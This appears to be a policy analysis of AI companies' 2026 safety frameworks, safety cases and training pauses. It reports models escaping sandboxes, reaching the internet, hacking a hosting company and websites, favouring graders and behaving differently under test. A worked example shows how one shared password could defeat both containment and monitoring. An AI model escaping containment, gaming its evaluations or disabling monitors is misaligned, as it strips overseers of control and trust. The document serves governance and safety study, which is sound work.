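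Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 990. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. The second model would appear to have made all the progress from GPT-3.5 to a model that solves open mathematical problems, although it predicts the text no better.

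Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. The companies would also need to use the same text, since each now tests on its own private code. An outside body could hold that text and run the test, which would keep the text out of training data and prevent companies from grading themselves.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan noted in a 4 December reply to OpenAI that its GPT-4o and o1 models have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The improvement came from later training. Kaplan argued that companies that capped only pretraining would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. The evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to favour its grader gives this argument some support.

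Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this effect for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods still open to them.

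A perplexity cap could therefore slow development, but it would be a poor limit on what models can do. Perplexity might be more useful for deciding when to run other tests. For example, companies could agree to run their full set of danger tests each time the loss fell by 0.01, with a separate schedule based on the computing power used in reinforcement learning.

### How the policies have changed

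Even a precise limit protects people only if the company keeps it. The three companies have changed their policies many times, and these are some of the changes that matter most:

| Date | Company | Change | How close its models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extends the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six | No model yet needed the next level of safeguards |
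| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops required tests for persuasion; allows changes in response to rivals | Two months later, models were approaching High in biology |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Eight days before it first applied the standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and reviews of large internal deployments | Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert level for cyberattacks |
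| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its unilateral promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | Two weeks after it warned that the research threshold was hard to rule out |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrows its research threshold | One week before the date by which METR thinks models may have crossed it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a rewrite and requires new monitoring | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |

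The timing of the revisions looks suspicious, but the companies may also have found faults in their rules because people study a rule most closely when they are about to apply it. The American defence programmes described earlier also had both good and bad reasons to change their requirements. A better way to tell whether a standard has fallen is to apply the old and new rules to the same model. The standard has fallen if the new rule permits something the old one would have stopped, even if the company had a good reason for the change.

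Anthropic's 2024 revision lowered a standard that the company had just missed, by doubling the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and said the longer interval would prevent rushed work. This is plausible, but doubling the interval is a large response to a three-day delay. At the doubling times estimated from METR's data since then, a model's time horizon could grow by a factor of 2.6 to 7 in six months.

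The same revision removed the requirement for a sixfold safety margin in computing power. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. This change is easier to defend as learning, because a margin that nobody can check offers little protection. But Anthropic replaced the margin with informal estimates, which outsiders can't check either.

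One of the two changes that drew criticism in OpenAI's 2025 revision concerned tests for whether a model could spread disinformation, which Fortune (2025) reported had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with manipulation than testing beforehand. But the EU code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's governance framework covers the subject again, although its approach there is still exploratory.

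The other change allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause still makes OpenAI's criterion depend on its least careful competitor, so a model could become acceptable without becoming safer.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security had to keep out. The earlier wording exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new wording exempted all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the standard was mainly meant to prevent misuse by large numbers of users, which was more likely to come from jailbreaks than from theft. The policy's change log doesn't record whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard, so readers can't tell whether the change corrected an unnecessary requirement or removed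 one that Anthropic was about to fail.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy. Until then, it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they have all shown that their own models are safe. It may also choose to pause in other cases.

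*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep. GovAI welcomes the new risk reports but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. This seems a fair judgement of Anthropic's honesty. Still, Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its research threshold led to plans and reports under the current policy, whereas the earlier policy would probably have obliged it to hold back models until it had the required safeguards.

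Some of those plans produce results that people can check. Anthropic aimed, by January 2027, to be at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its reward scheme for outside testers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported reaching this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the results of reward schemes that ran from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a comparison to meet, but Anthropic itself judged the comparison.

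Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress constant, even if AI greatly sped it up. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate doesn't suggest. This is a reasonable clarification, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. It was the second change to the definition in just over three months, and METR thinks models may have crossed even the narrower version a week later. Publishing an assessment under both definitions would have shown whether the new wording changed the result.

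OpenAI's changes in August 2026, by contrast, mostly made its rules stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had decided its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted its models. One of them had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI wasn't monitoring because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. This is a clear case of learning, because the company tightened a rule in response to new evidence.

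The rewrite could still make the thresholds stricter or looser. Astra is a simple test case because OpenAI classified it under the old wording and published much of the evidence. If a model with the same abilities would no longer need special safeguards during development under the new wording, OpenAI would have lowered its standard.

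## Accepting a training run on a reviewed argument

A model can meet a pass mark and still be unsafe, for example because it behaves better when it recognises a test. A safety case lets a company weigh test scores together with other evidence, such as how secure the training environment is and how quickly staff respond to alarms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a particular context, but a company can also write one for a training run. The main claim might be "this run is safe enough to continue for another week". The writers break this claim into sub-claims and give the evidence and assumptions behind each, and reviewers decide whether the argument holds.

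### A case with three sub-claims

Suppose a company is training an AI agent in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. It will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance that during the next week the agent gets out and causes harm before anyone stops it. Its safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has at most a 1 in 10 chance of trying to get out | It made no attempt in 30 simulated weeks | It behaves the same way in real training |
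| If it tries, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding | Security engineers tried 60 different attacks, and none worked | It doesn't know better attacks than the engineers |
| If it gets out, staff have at most a 1 in 20 chance of failing to stop it in time | Staff stopped all 60 staged escapes in time | It can't interfere with the monitoring system |

The figures come from the 3/*n* rule for records with no failures. If all three sub-claims hold, the chance of harm is at most 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000.

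The case still holds if any one sub-claim fails, because the chance stays within the limit. If the agent is certain to try, the chance rises to 1 in 400. If the sandbox doesn't work at all, or if staff never stop an escape in time, it rises to 1 in 200.

But suppose one administrator password controls both the sandbox and the monitoring system, and the agent finds it in a file. The agent can then leave the sandbox and turn off the monitoring. Two sub-claims fail together, and the chance of harm rises to 1 in 10, ten times the limit. The case therefore depends on no single password controlling both systems. That assumption isn't in the table, and a team that checked each row separately could easily miss it.

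The company also can't renew this case indefinitely. A 1 in 100 chance each week adds up to about 41% over a year, so a long run would need a stricter weekly limit.

### Origins and the Nimrod

A safety case requires the operator to show why its own system is safe, instead of only following a list of rules. This suits new technology, because regulators can't write detailed rules for a system that nobody has built before. Safety cases grew out of the licensing of British nuclear sites, which followed a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Britain also required them for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and for railway operators in 1994. They also became common for air traffic services and British military aircraft.

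According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), safety engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for and specifying the conditions in which the system will operate. They start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. A company that writes its case the week before a deadline and then files it away loses much of the benefit.

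A safety case failed to prevent the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, leaving about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

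Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised the method itself in 2011. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a habit called confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" had a similar purpose.

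These criticisms apply strongly to AI companies, since the team that writes the case usually wants the run to continue. In the example, a team looking for reassurance would stage a 61st escape instead of searching the sandbox for passwords, which could expose a problem.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the documented safety case it wants before any frontier RL run continues. Until then, it had relied partly on individual checks. For example, it required Astra to undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use by staff, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). A safety case would combine such results with evidence about security and monitoring.

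The case has three technical parts, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account of the guidelines on a Chinese financial news site:

- **Alignment training.** Software and people check the training data, and developers adjust the graders. AI agents find and repair flawed tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
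- **Containment.** Developers secure both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They store records of what agents do in training, testing and internal deployment in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Real-time monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. Every urgent alert has a response deadline, and if nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the affected runs stop automatically.

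Automatic suspension is the most testable of these measures because nobody has to decide to stop. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it, and an engineer could acknowledge one without investigating it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for likely security violations partly addresses this problem by requiring a conclusive finding that the alarm is false.

After the writers finish the case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. This directly answers Leveson's criticism, since one person's job is to find the evidence that the writers overlooked. The review's value will depend on how much time and access that person gets.

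Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Suppose each of three reviewers would spot a fatal flaw 60% of the time. All three would miss it about 6% of the time if they worked independently, but could miss it as often as 40% of the time if they all relied on the same dissenting report. Separate vetoes also cause more false stops. If each reviewer wrongly vetoes 10% of sound cases, together they block up to 27%.

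According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders in charge of a training run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. This could encourage them to invest in safety, but it could also encourage them to report fewer incidents unless the reviews give credit for finding problems.

Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. The company also needs a plan to pause every affected run as soon as someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. In the example, finding the shared password would trigger that plan even if the agent had never used it.

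Pausing a run doesn't undo what the model has already done. It may have written training data for another model or graded that model's answers. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model, so they can remove its effects if necessary.

The guidelines also cover investigations of serious misalignment. Researchers should run experiments to find the cause, for example by removing one part of the training and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Staff can apply to see the original records. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

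OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. For now it requires structured documentation, which may fall well short of a full safety case. In September the company was still putting the guidelines into practice.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

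Anthropic's *Risk Report* of 14 August 2026 contains a 186-page argument in a similar style. It assesses models Anthropic had already built, including one that only its own staff use, whereas OpenAI's guidelines call for a case before training continues.

The most structured part concerns misalignment, in which a model deliberately does something harmful. Anthropic divides this risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain ones. For each kind,

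risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula is sound, but Anthropic can't measure these quantities well. It supports its estimates with numbered claims and gives the result as a rating in words. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the claims one by one. Some of the most important are:

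| Anthropic's claim | Main support | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions | A model with such capabilities might hide them in tests |
| Severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Alignment assessments and other evidence | Models that recognise tests may undermine the assessments more than Anthropic allows |
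| Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment in certain situations is low | Mostly past experience | The support is weak |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | An analysis of eight ways a model could cause catastrophe | Harm could come by a route that isn't on the list |

Covert capabilities play the same role here as the shared password in the example. Anthropic accepts that if its models had strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would fail too. It also disclosed that its training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would weaken a case that relies on reading that reasoning.

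Anthropic's record of noticing problems is also a reason for doubt. During its evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in a few cases. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to conduct a large review of old records.

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It chose the higher rating because it was uncertain, although its claims taken together implied that the risk was very low. Mowshowitz agreed that "very low" would have been too confident. Anthropic was also less sure than before of its "low" rating for automated research, partly because models had become too capable for its best tests.

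Another rating changed because a safeguard had been off. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Anthropic didn't know this in February and has since downgraded the safety verdict it gave then. The argument for that verdict could have been perfectly logical and still wrong, because its readers would have had no reason to suspect that the filters were off.

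Outside review has had mixed results. METR examined the February report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its view that the risk was very low. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR later reviewed the August report and accepted the "low" rating for automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could also have requested an external review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote.

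METR's February verdict shows why a company needs to decide in advance what a failed review means. An argument can be inadequate even if its conclusion is true, so unless the burden of proof is on the company, it can continue with a case that reviewers have rejected.

### Is a safety case a testable criterion?

A safety case under OpenAI's guidelines is only partly testable by the five-part yardstick. It identifies who decides and what a veto does, and its sub-claims can have measures, numbers and test conditions. But the overall claim that the run is safe enough depends on judgement.

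Many of the assumptions can become stop criteria. The following criterion for the shared password has all five parts. Once an hour, software collects every password and access key in the sandbox and tries each of them on the monitoring system. If one works, the run stops automatically, and the head of security has a day to decide whether the case can be repaired.

The assumption about better attacks is harder to check, but the company could give the agent a copy of the sandbox and ask it to break out. If the agent found a way out that the engineers had missed, the company would stop the run. If it failed, that would be weaker evidence, since the agent might not have tried its hardest. The assumption that the agent behaves the same way in simulations as in real training may never be fully testable, but the company could still stop the run after the first confirmed escape attempt.

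OpenAI has since applied this approach to internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, it announced in November that it trains its models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. After a halt order, the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic could have similarly protected its February case by sending a harmless test request through the contractors' system each day to check that the filters blocked it. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day over eleven months, so many could still have got through between daily checks, but far fewer than 133 million.

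If a company also scored the whole case, giving one point for each well-supported sub-claim and requiring 18 out of 20, a case could pass without good support for its sub-claims about containment and monitoring. The company could give those sub-claims more weight, but it would then have to judge how much more. Multiplying probabilities, as in the example, is better but still depends on having found the important assumptions. The overlooked password increased the risk from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 10.

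Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. With unclear standards and strong pressure to continue, auditors could approve dangerous models. Westover also thinks that a system that only blocks dangerous deployments may act too late, and that it does not account for theft of a model or the methods for building it. Such a system could also discourage companies from running the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

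OpenAI's guidelines address some of these objections, because they apply during training and cover the security of research systems, but they don't address the objection about judgement. Westover suggests simpler rules as a stopgap, such as a ban on using AI models for AI research until six months after they are made. An auditor could check such a rule much more easily than a safety case, using only the date the model was made and a record of its use. But the rule would also delay harmless models and, after six months, permit dangerous ones. A company could use both, with the simple rule as a minimum that no argument can override.

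Long doubts that safety engineers' methods transfer easily to advanced AI. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe when used as intended under stated conditions. A general-purpose model can be used in a wide range of conditions after release, and some users will try to misuse it. The conditions of a training run are easier to specify because the company chooses the tasks and controls the computers. But the usual approach doesn't prepare engineers for a system that may look for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

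The company can test its reviewers, even though it can't turn their judgement into a score. It could give them 20 old safety cases, five with a fatal flaw added by an outside expert, and count how many of the five they veto. Five flawed cases would give only a rough result, but if the reviewers missed three, the company would have good reason not to rely on their approval of the next run.

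## The training pauses of 2026: what triggered them and what allowed work to resume

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government held back frontier AI work about a dozen times. Only one of these stops clearly followed a threshold that a company had set in advance. Most of the others followed an incident or a judgement by company leaders. In several of the incidents, a model had reached systems that its developers meant to keep off limits. The companies explained fairly well why they stopped, but were much vaguer about the conditions for resuming.

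### Anthropic's models in April and June

In April, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, Claude Mythos, from the public. It later released the model. In June, the US Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also called for an industry-wide slowdown and filed to sell shares to the public in the same six-month period.

These two stops are little help in writing criteria, because it is unclear what evidence would have ended either of them. Withholding a model is one of the mildest ways to stop, since the company can still use it internally and train its successor. The June suspension, by contrast, was the only stop that year that a company didn't choose for itself.

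### OpenAI's stops in July and August

After one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters. The pause covered frontier models in any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

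In the same month, OpenAI suspended staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model had failed in new ways that the tests before internal deployment had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures, much as the agent developers whom Cannavale and colleagues interviewed turned mistakes into requirements.

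In August, OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a written threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the requirement as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' description is closer to what happened, since work that already met the rules could continue.

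This stop also had the best criterion of the summer for resuming work. A workload stayed paused until engineers had moved it to a new environment that met the stricter rules. One rule was that breaking into a single workload or service should not give an attacker access to the internet or other internal networks. Engineers can test this by taking over one service and seeing what they can reach from it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, so the research most likely to justify restarting the rest was the first to resume.

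On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns, but the Associated Press later counted the July stop as the first. No threshold required the two-week pause. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident, the evidence about Astra and its rapid research progress, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

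During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. The announcement gives the length of the pause but no condition for ending it. Readers can't tell whether training would have restarted on day 15 if these attacks had exposed a serious flaw on day 13.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and tests. It could have defined how much evidence was enough by choosing three smaller runs of increasing size and requiring that attempts to bypass restrictions become no more common from one run to the next. A rising rate would have been a warning about the largest run.

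### The September halt

The next stop came after an assumption in a safety case failed. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

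The first assumption was false, but the second held. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it within another three.

OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September, it had also decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models carried on as normal. The halt ended on 1 October.

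Widening the halt made sense because other runs may have relied on the same faulty control. OpenAI widened it in a separate decision, after stopping the first run. Under its guidelines of 28 September, the wider halt would be immediate.

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a looser version, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

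The first condition is close to testable, because engineers can try the same route again and check that it is blocked. The second requires only that the red-teaming take place, whatever the results. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents attacking its strengthened training environment had found new ways out of it. A stricter condition might have required that 1,000 agent-hours of attacks find no route to the internet that engineers haven't closed.

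Neither condition covers the model's tendency to get around restrictions. OpenAI responded to that tendency by abandoning the run. According to 北京商报, the company planned to start a new run with more alignment measures, even though the old run's reward system already penalised this kind of escape. Discarding a run is costly, but it avoids having to prove that further training has fixed the model.

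### Anthropic's delays in the autumn

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it announced "temporary pace changes" of its own. 北京商报 reported in late September that Anthropic had paused non-essential training, frozen the configuration of some RL environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

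Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays on 30 November. In the largest, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the decision.

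Earlier that month, Anthropic had declared that its automated-research threshold had been met, but its policy doesn't require a halt at that threshold, and Amodei attributed the delay to the higher standard, which he didn't specify. He wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This at least gives a date for the next decision, which most of the other stops lacked.

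Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Classifier performance would be one of the easiest conditions for resuming to make testable. For instance, the classifiers might have to catch 99% of the harmful requests in a hidden set while blocking no more than 1% of harmless ones. Separately, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

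The last measure is an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes later models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for legislation.

### How testable the resume criteria were

The table grades the conditions for resuming work after the main stops. The second column gives the threshold, incident or judgement that prompted each stop.

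| Stop | Prompted by | Measure | Number | Test conditions | Consequence | Who decides, by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos withheld (April) | Company decision | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: Anthropic |
| Two Anthropic models suspended (June) | Government decision | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: Commerce Department |
| Some Astra work paused (August) | Threshold | Yes: security rules met | No | Partly | Yes | No |
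| RL paused for two weeks (August) | Incident, threshold and judgement | Partly: security and monitoring | No | No | Partly | No |
| Largest RL run on hold (August) | Judgement | Partly: evidence of alignment | No | Partly: smaller runs | Yes | No |
| Most capable models halted (September) | Incident | Partly: gap closed, red-teaming done | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Pretraining delayed (November) | Judgement | Partly: alignment and security | Partly: at least six weeks | No | Yes | Partly: Anthropic, in January |
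| General releases on hold (November) | Judgement | Partly: quality of classifiers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wait before capabilities research (November) | Rule for each new model | Yes: days elapsed | Yes: 14 | Partly | Yes | Partly: after 14 days |

The 14-day wait does best, although Anthropic would still have to define when the wait starts and how different a model must be to count as new. But it is the only condition that a dangerous model could meet just by existing for long enough. The wait gives people time to find problems, and Anthropic would need a separate rule for what to do if they found one.

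None of the other conditions for resuming work sets a numerical threshold for safety itself. The companies may have more exact standards that they keep private. Publishing some details could help attackers, but a company could, for example, publish the catch rate it requires of a classifier without revealing the test requests.

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His company's delays in November show why such a law would need precise wording. If the rule were that models need "a higher standard of alignment and security", a regulator and a company could disagree about almost any case.

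### Stop rules for a single job

OpenAI's rules for individual jobs are much more exact. Its monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to larger AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For likely violations of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes under the rule described earlier to rule out a false alarm or pause the job.

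This rule has all five parts of the yardstick and applies to a defined set of models and jobs. Its weak points are the words "likely" and "conclusively" and its reliance on people to act.

The second rule concerns how quickly a pause takes effect. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research inference workload and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

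The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, not from the start of the dangerous behaviour. If both earlier steps took their full 30 minutes, output would stop about an hour after the monitoring system first identified the problem, and the switch would account for 1% of that time. In September, the alert came 15 minutes after the incident and reached reviewers three minutes later. If they had used their full 30 minutes before ordering a stop, the stop would have taken effect about 49 minutes after the incident.

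OpenAI could cut this by pausing the job first and investigating afterwards. If a run had ten false alarms a week and each paused it for half an hour, it would lose five hours, or 3% of the week, which seems acceptable for the most serious alerts. OpenAI already pauses first when a model reaches the internet during a job.

Testing the switch is also easy. If OpenAI ordered stops on 300 randomly chosen jobs and all of them halted within 35 seconds, it could be 95% confident that the switch fails less than 1% of the time. Such drills are worthwhile because a stop rule is useless without a working switch, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. The drills should include jobs in which the model resists shutdown, since a switch that works on other jobs might fail on those.

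### Why criteria are easier to write for a job than for a programme

A job has a start, an owner, a list of permitted systems and a record of what it did, and a monitor can detect a forbidden connection. A programme's danger may instead come from many small gains in capability, none of which breaks a rule, as in the earlier example of ten models that each added 10% to the risk.

A false stop also does far more damage to a programme. A company that wrongly halts all its frontier work for six months may lose its customers and much of its staff to competitors. Its managers will therefore demand strong evidence before they halt work, and that evidence may arrive too late.

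Companies also get much more practice at deciding when to stop individual jobs. After 500 alerts, a team can count how many were false and adjust its rule. A company that halts most of its frontier work once or twice a year has almost no data on whether it stopped at the right point.

Restarting a programme is also harder than restarting a job. After a job breaks a network rule, engineers can close the gap and test the repair. If a company stopped its programme because nobody knew how to align more capable models, it would need a research result before restarting, and people may not agree in advance on what that result should be.

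The nearest thing to a stop criterion for Anthropic's whole programme is a remark in Amodei's essay. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The consequence is clear, but the condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. The remark doesn't specify what evidence should change their minds, so an outsider could never show that they had met the condition and carried on.

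A company that holds back its programme alone may also fall behind its rivals, which is part of OpenAI's argument for shared limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This risk is much smaller when a company stops a single job, since companies can do that every day without falling far behind.

Some rules for AI programmes are easy to write because they are based on something other than danger. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but preferred to block models that lack matching safeguards because blocking them would reward companies for making models safer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, preferred the limits on computing power. Lifland thinks disputes over which models to block are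 probably unavoidable because nobody can assess the risks well. Like Westover's six-month rule, limits on computing power avoid those disputes but don't track danger directly.

A company could also base a criterion for its programme on events in individual jobs. For example, if three jobs breached a critical security boundary within 30 days, the company would start no new frontier run until an outside reviewer had confirmed the cause of each breach and tested the repairs. The reviewer would have to report within 30 days, and the ban would continue without a favourable report. This criterion has all five parts. Staff would be tempted to understate how serious breaches were, so the reviewer would also need to see those classified as minor. The criterion would also miss a model that became dangerous without breaching a security boundary.

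### What the pauses cost and how much they delayed

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a ten-day job consisting entirely of monitored inference would take 12 days on the same computers. If monitored inference made up only 40% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 8% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the extra computing falls on OpenAI's own research and that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so the total is unknown.

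OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, but did not give an amount. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. This is weak evidence that pausing is good for business, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and there were rumours that weekend of a major research breakthrough at the company. But it suggests that a short, voluntary delay doesn't necessarily scare off investors.

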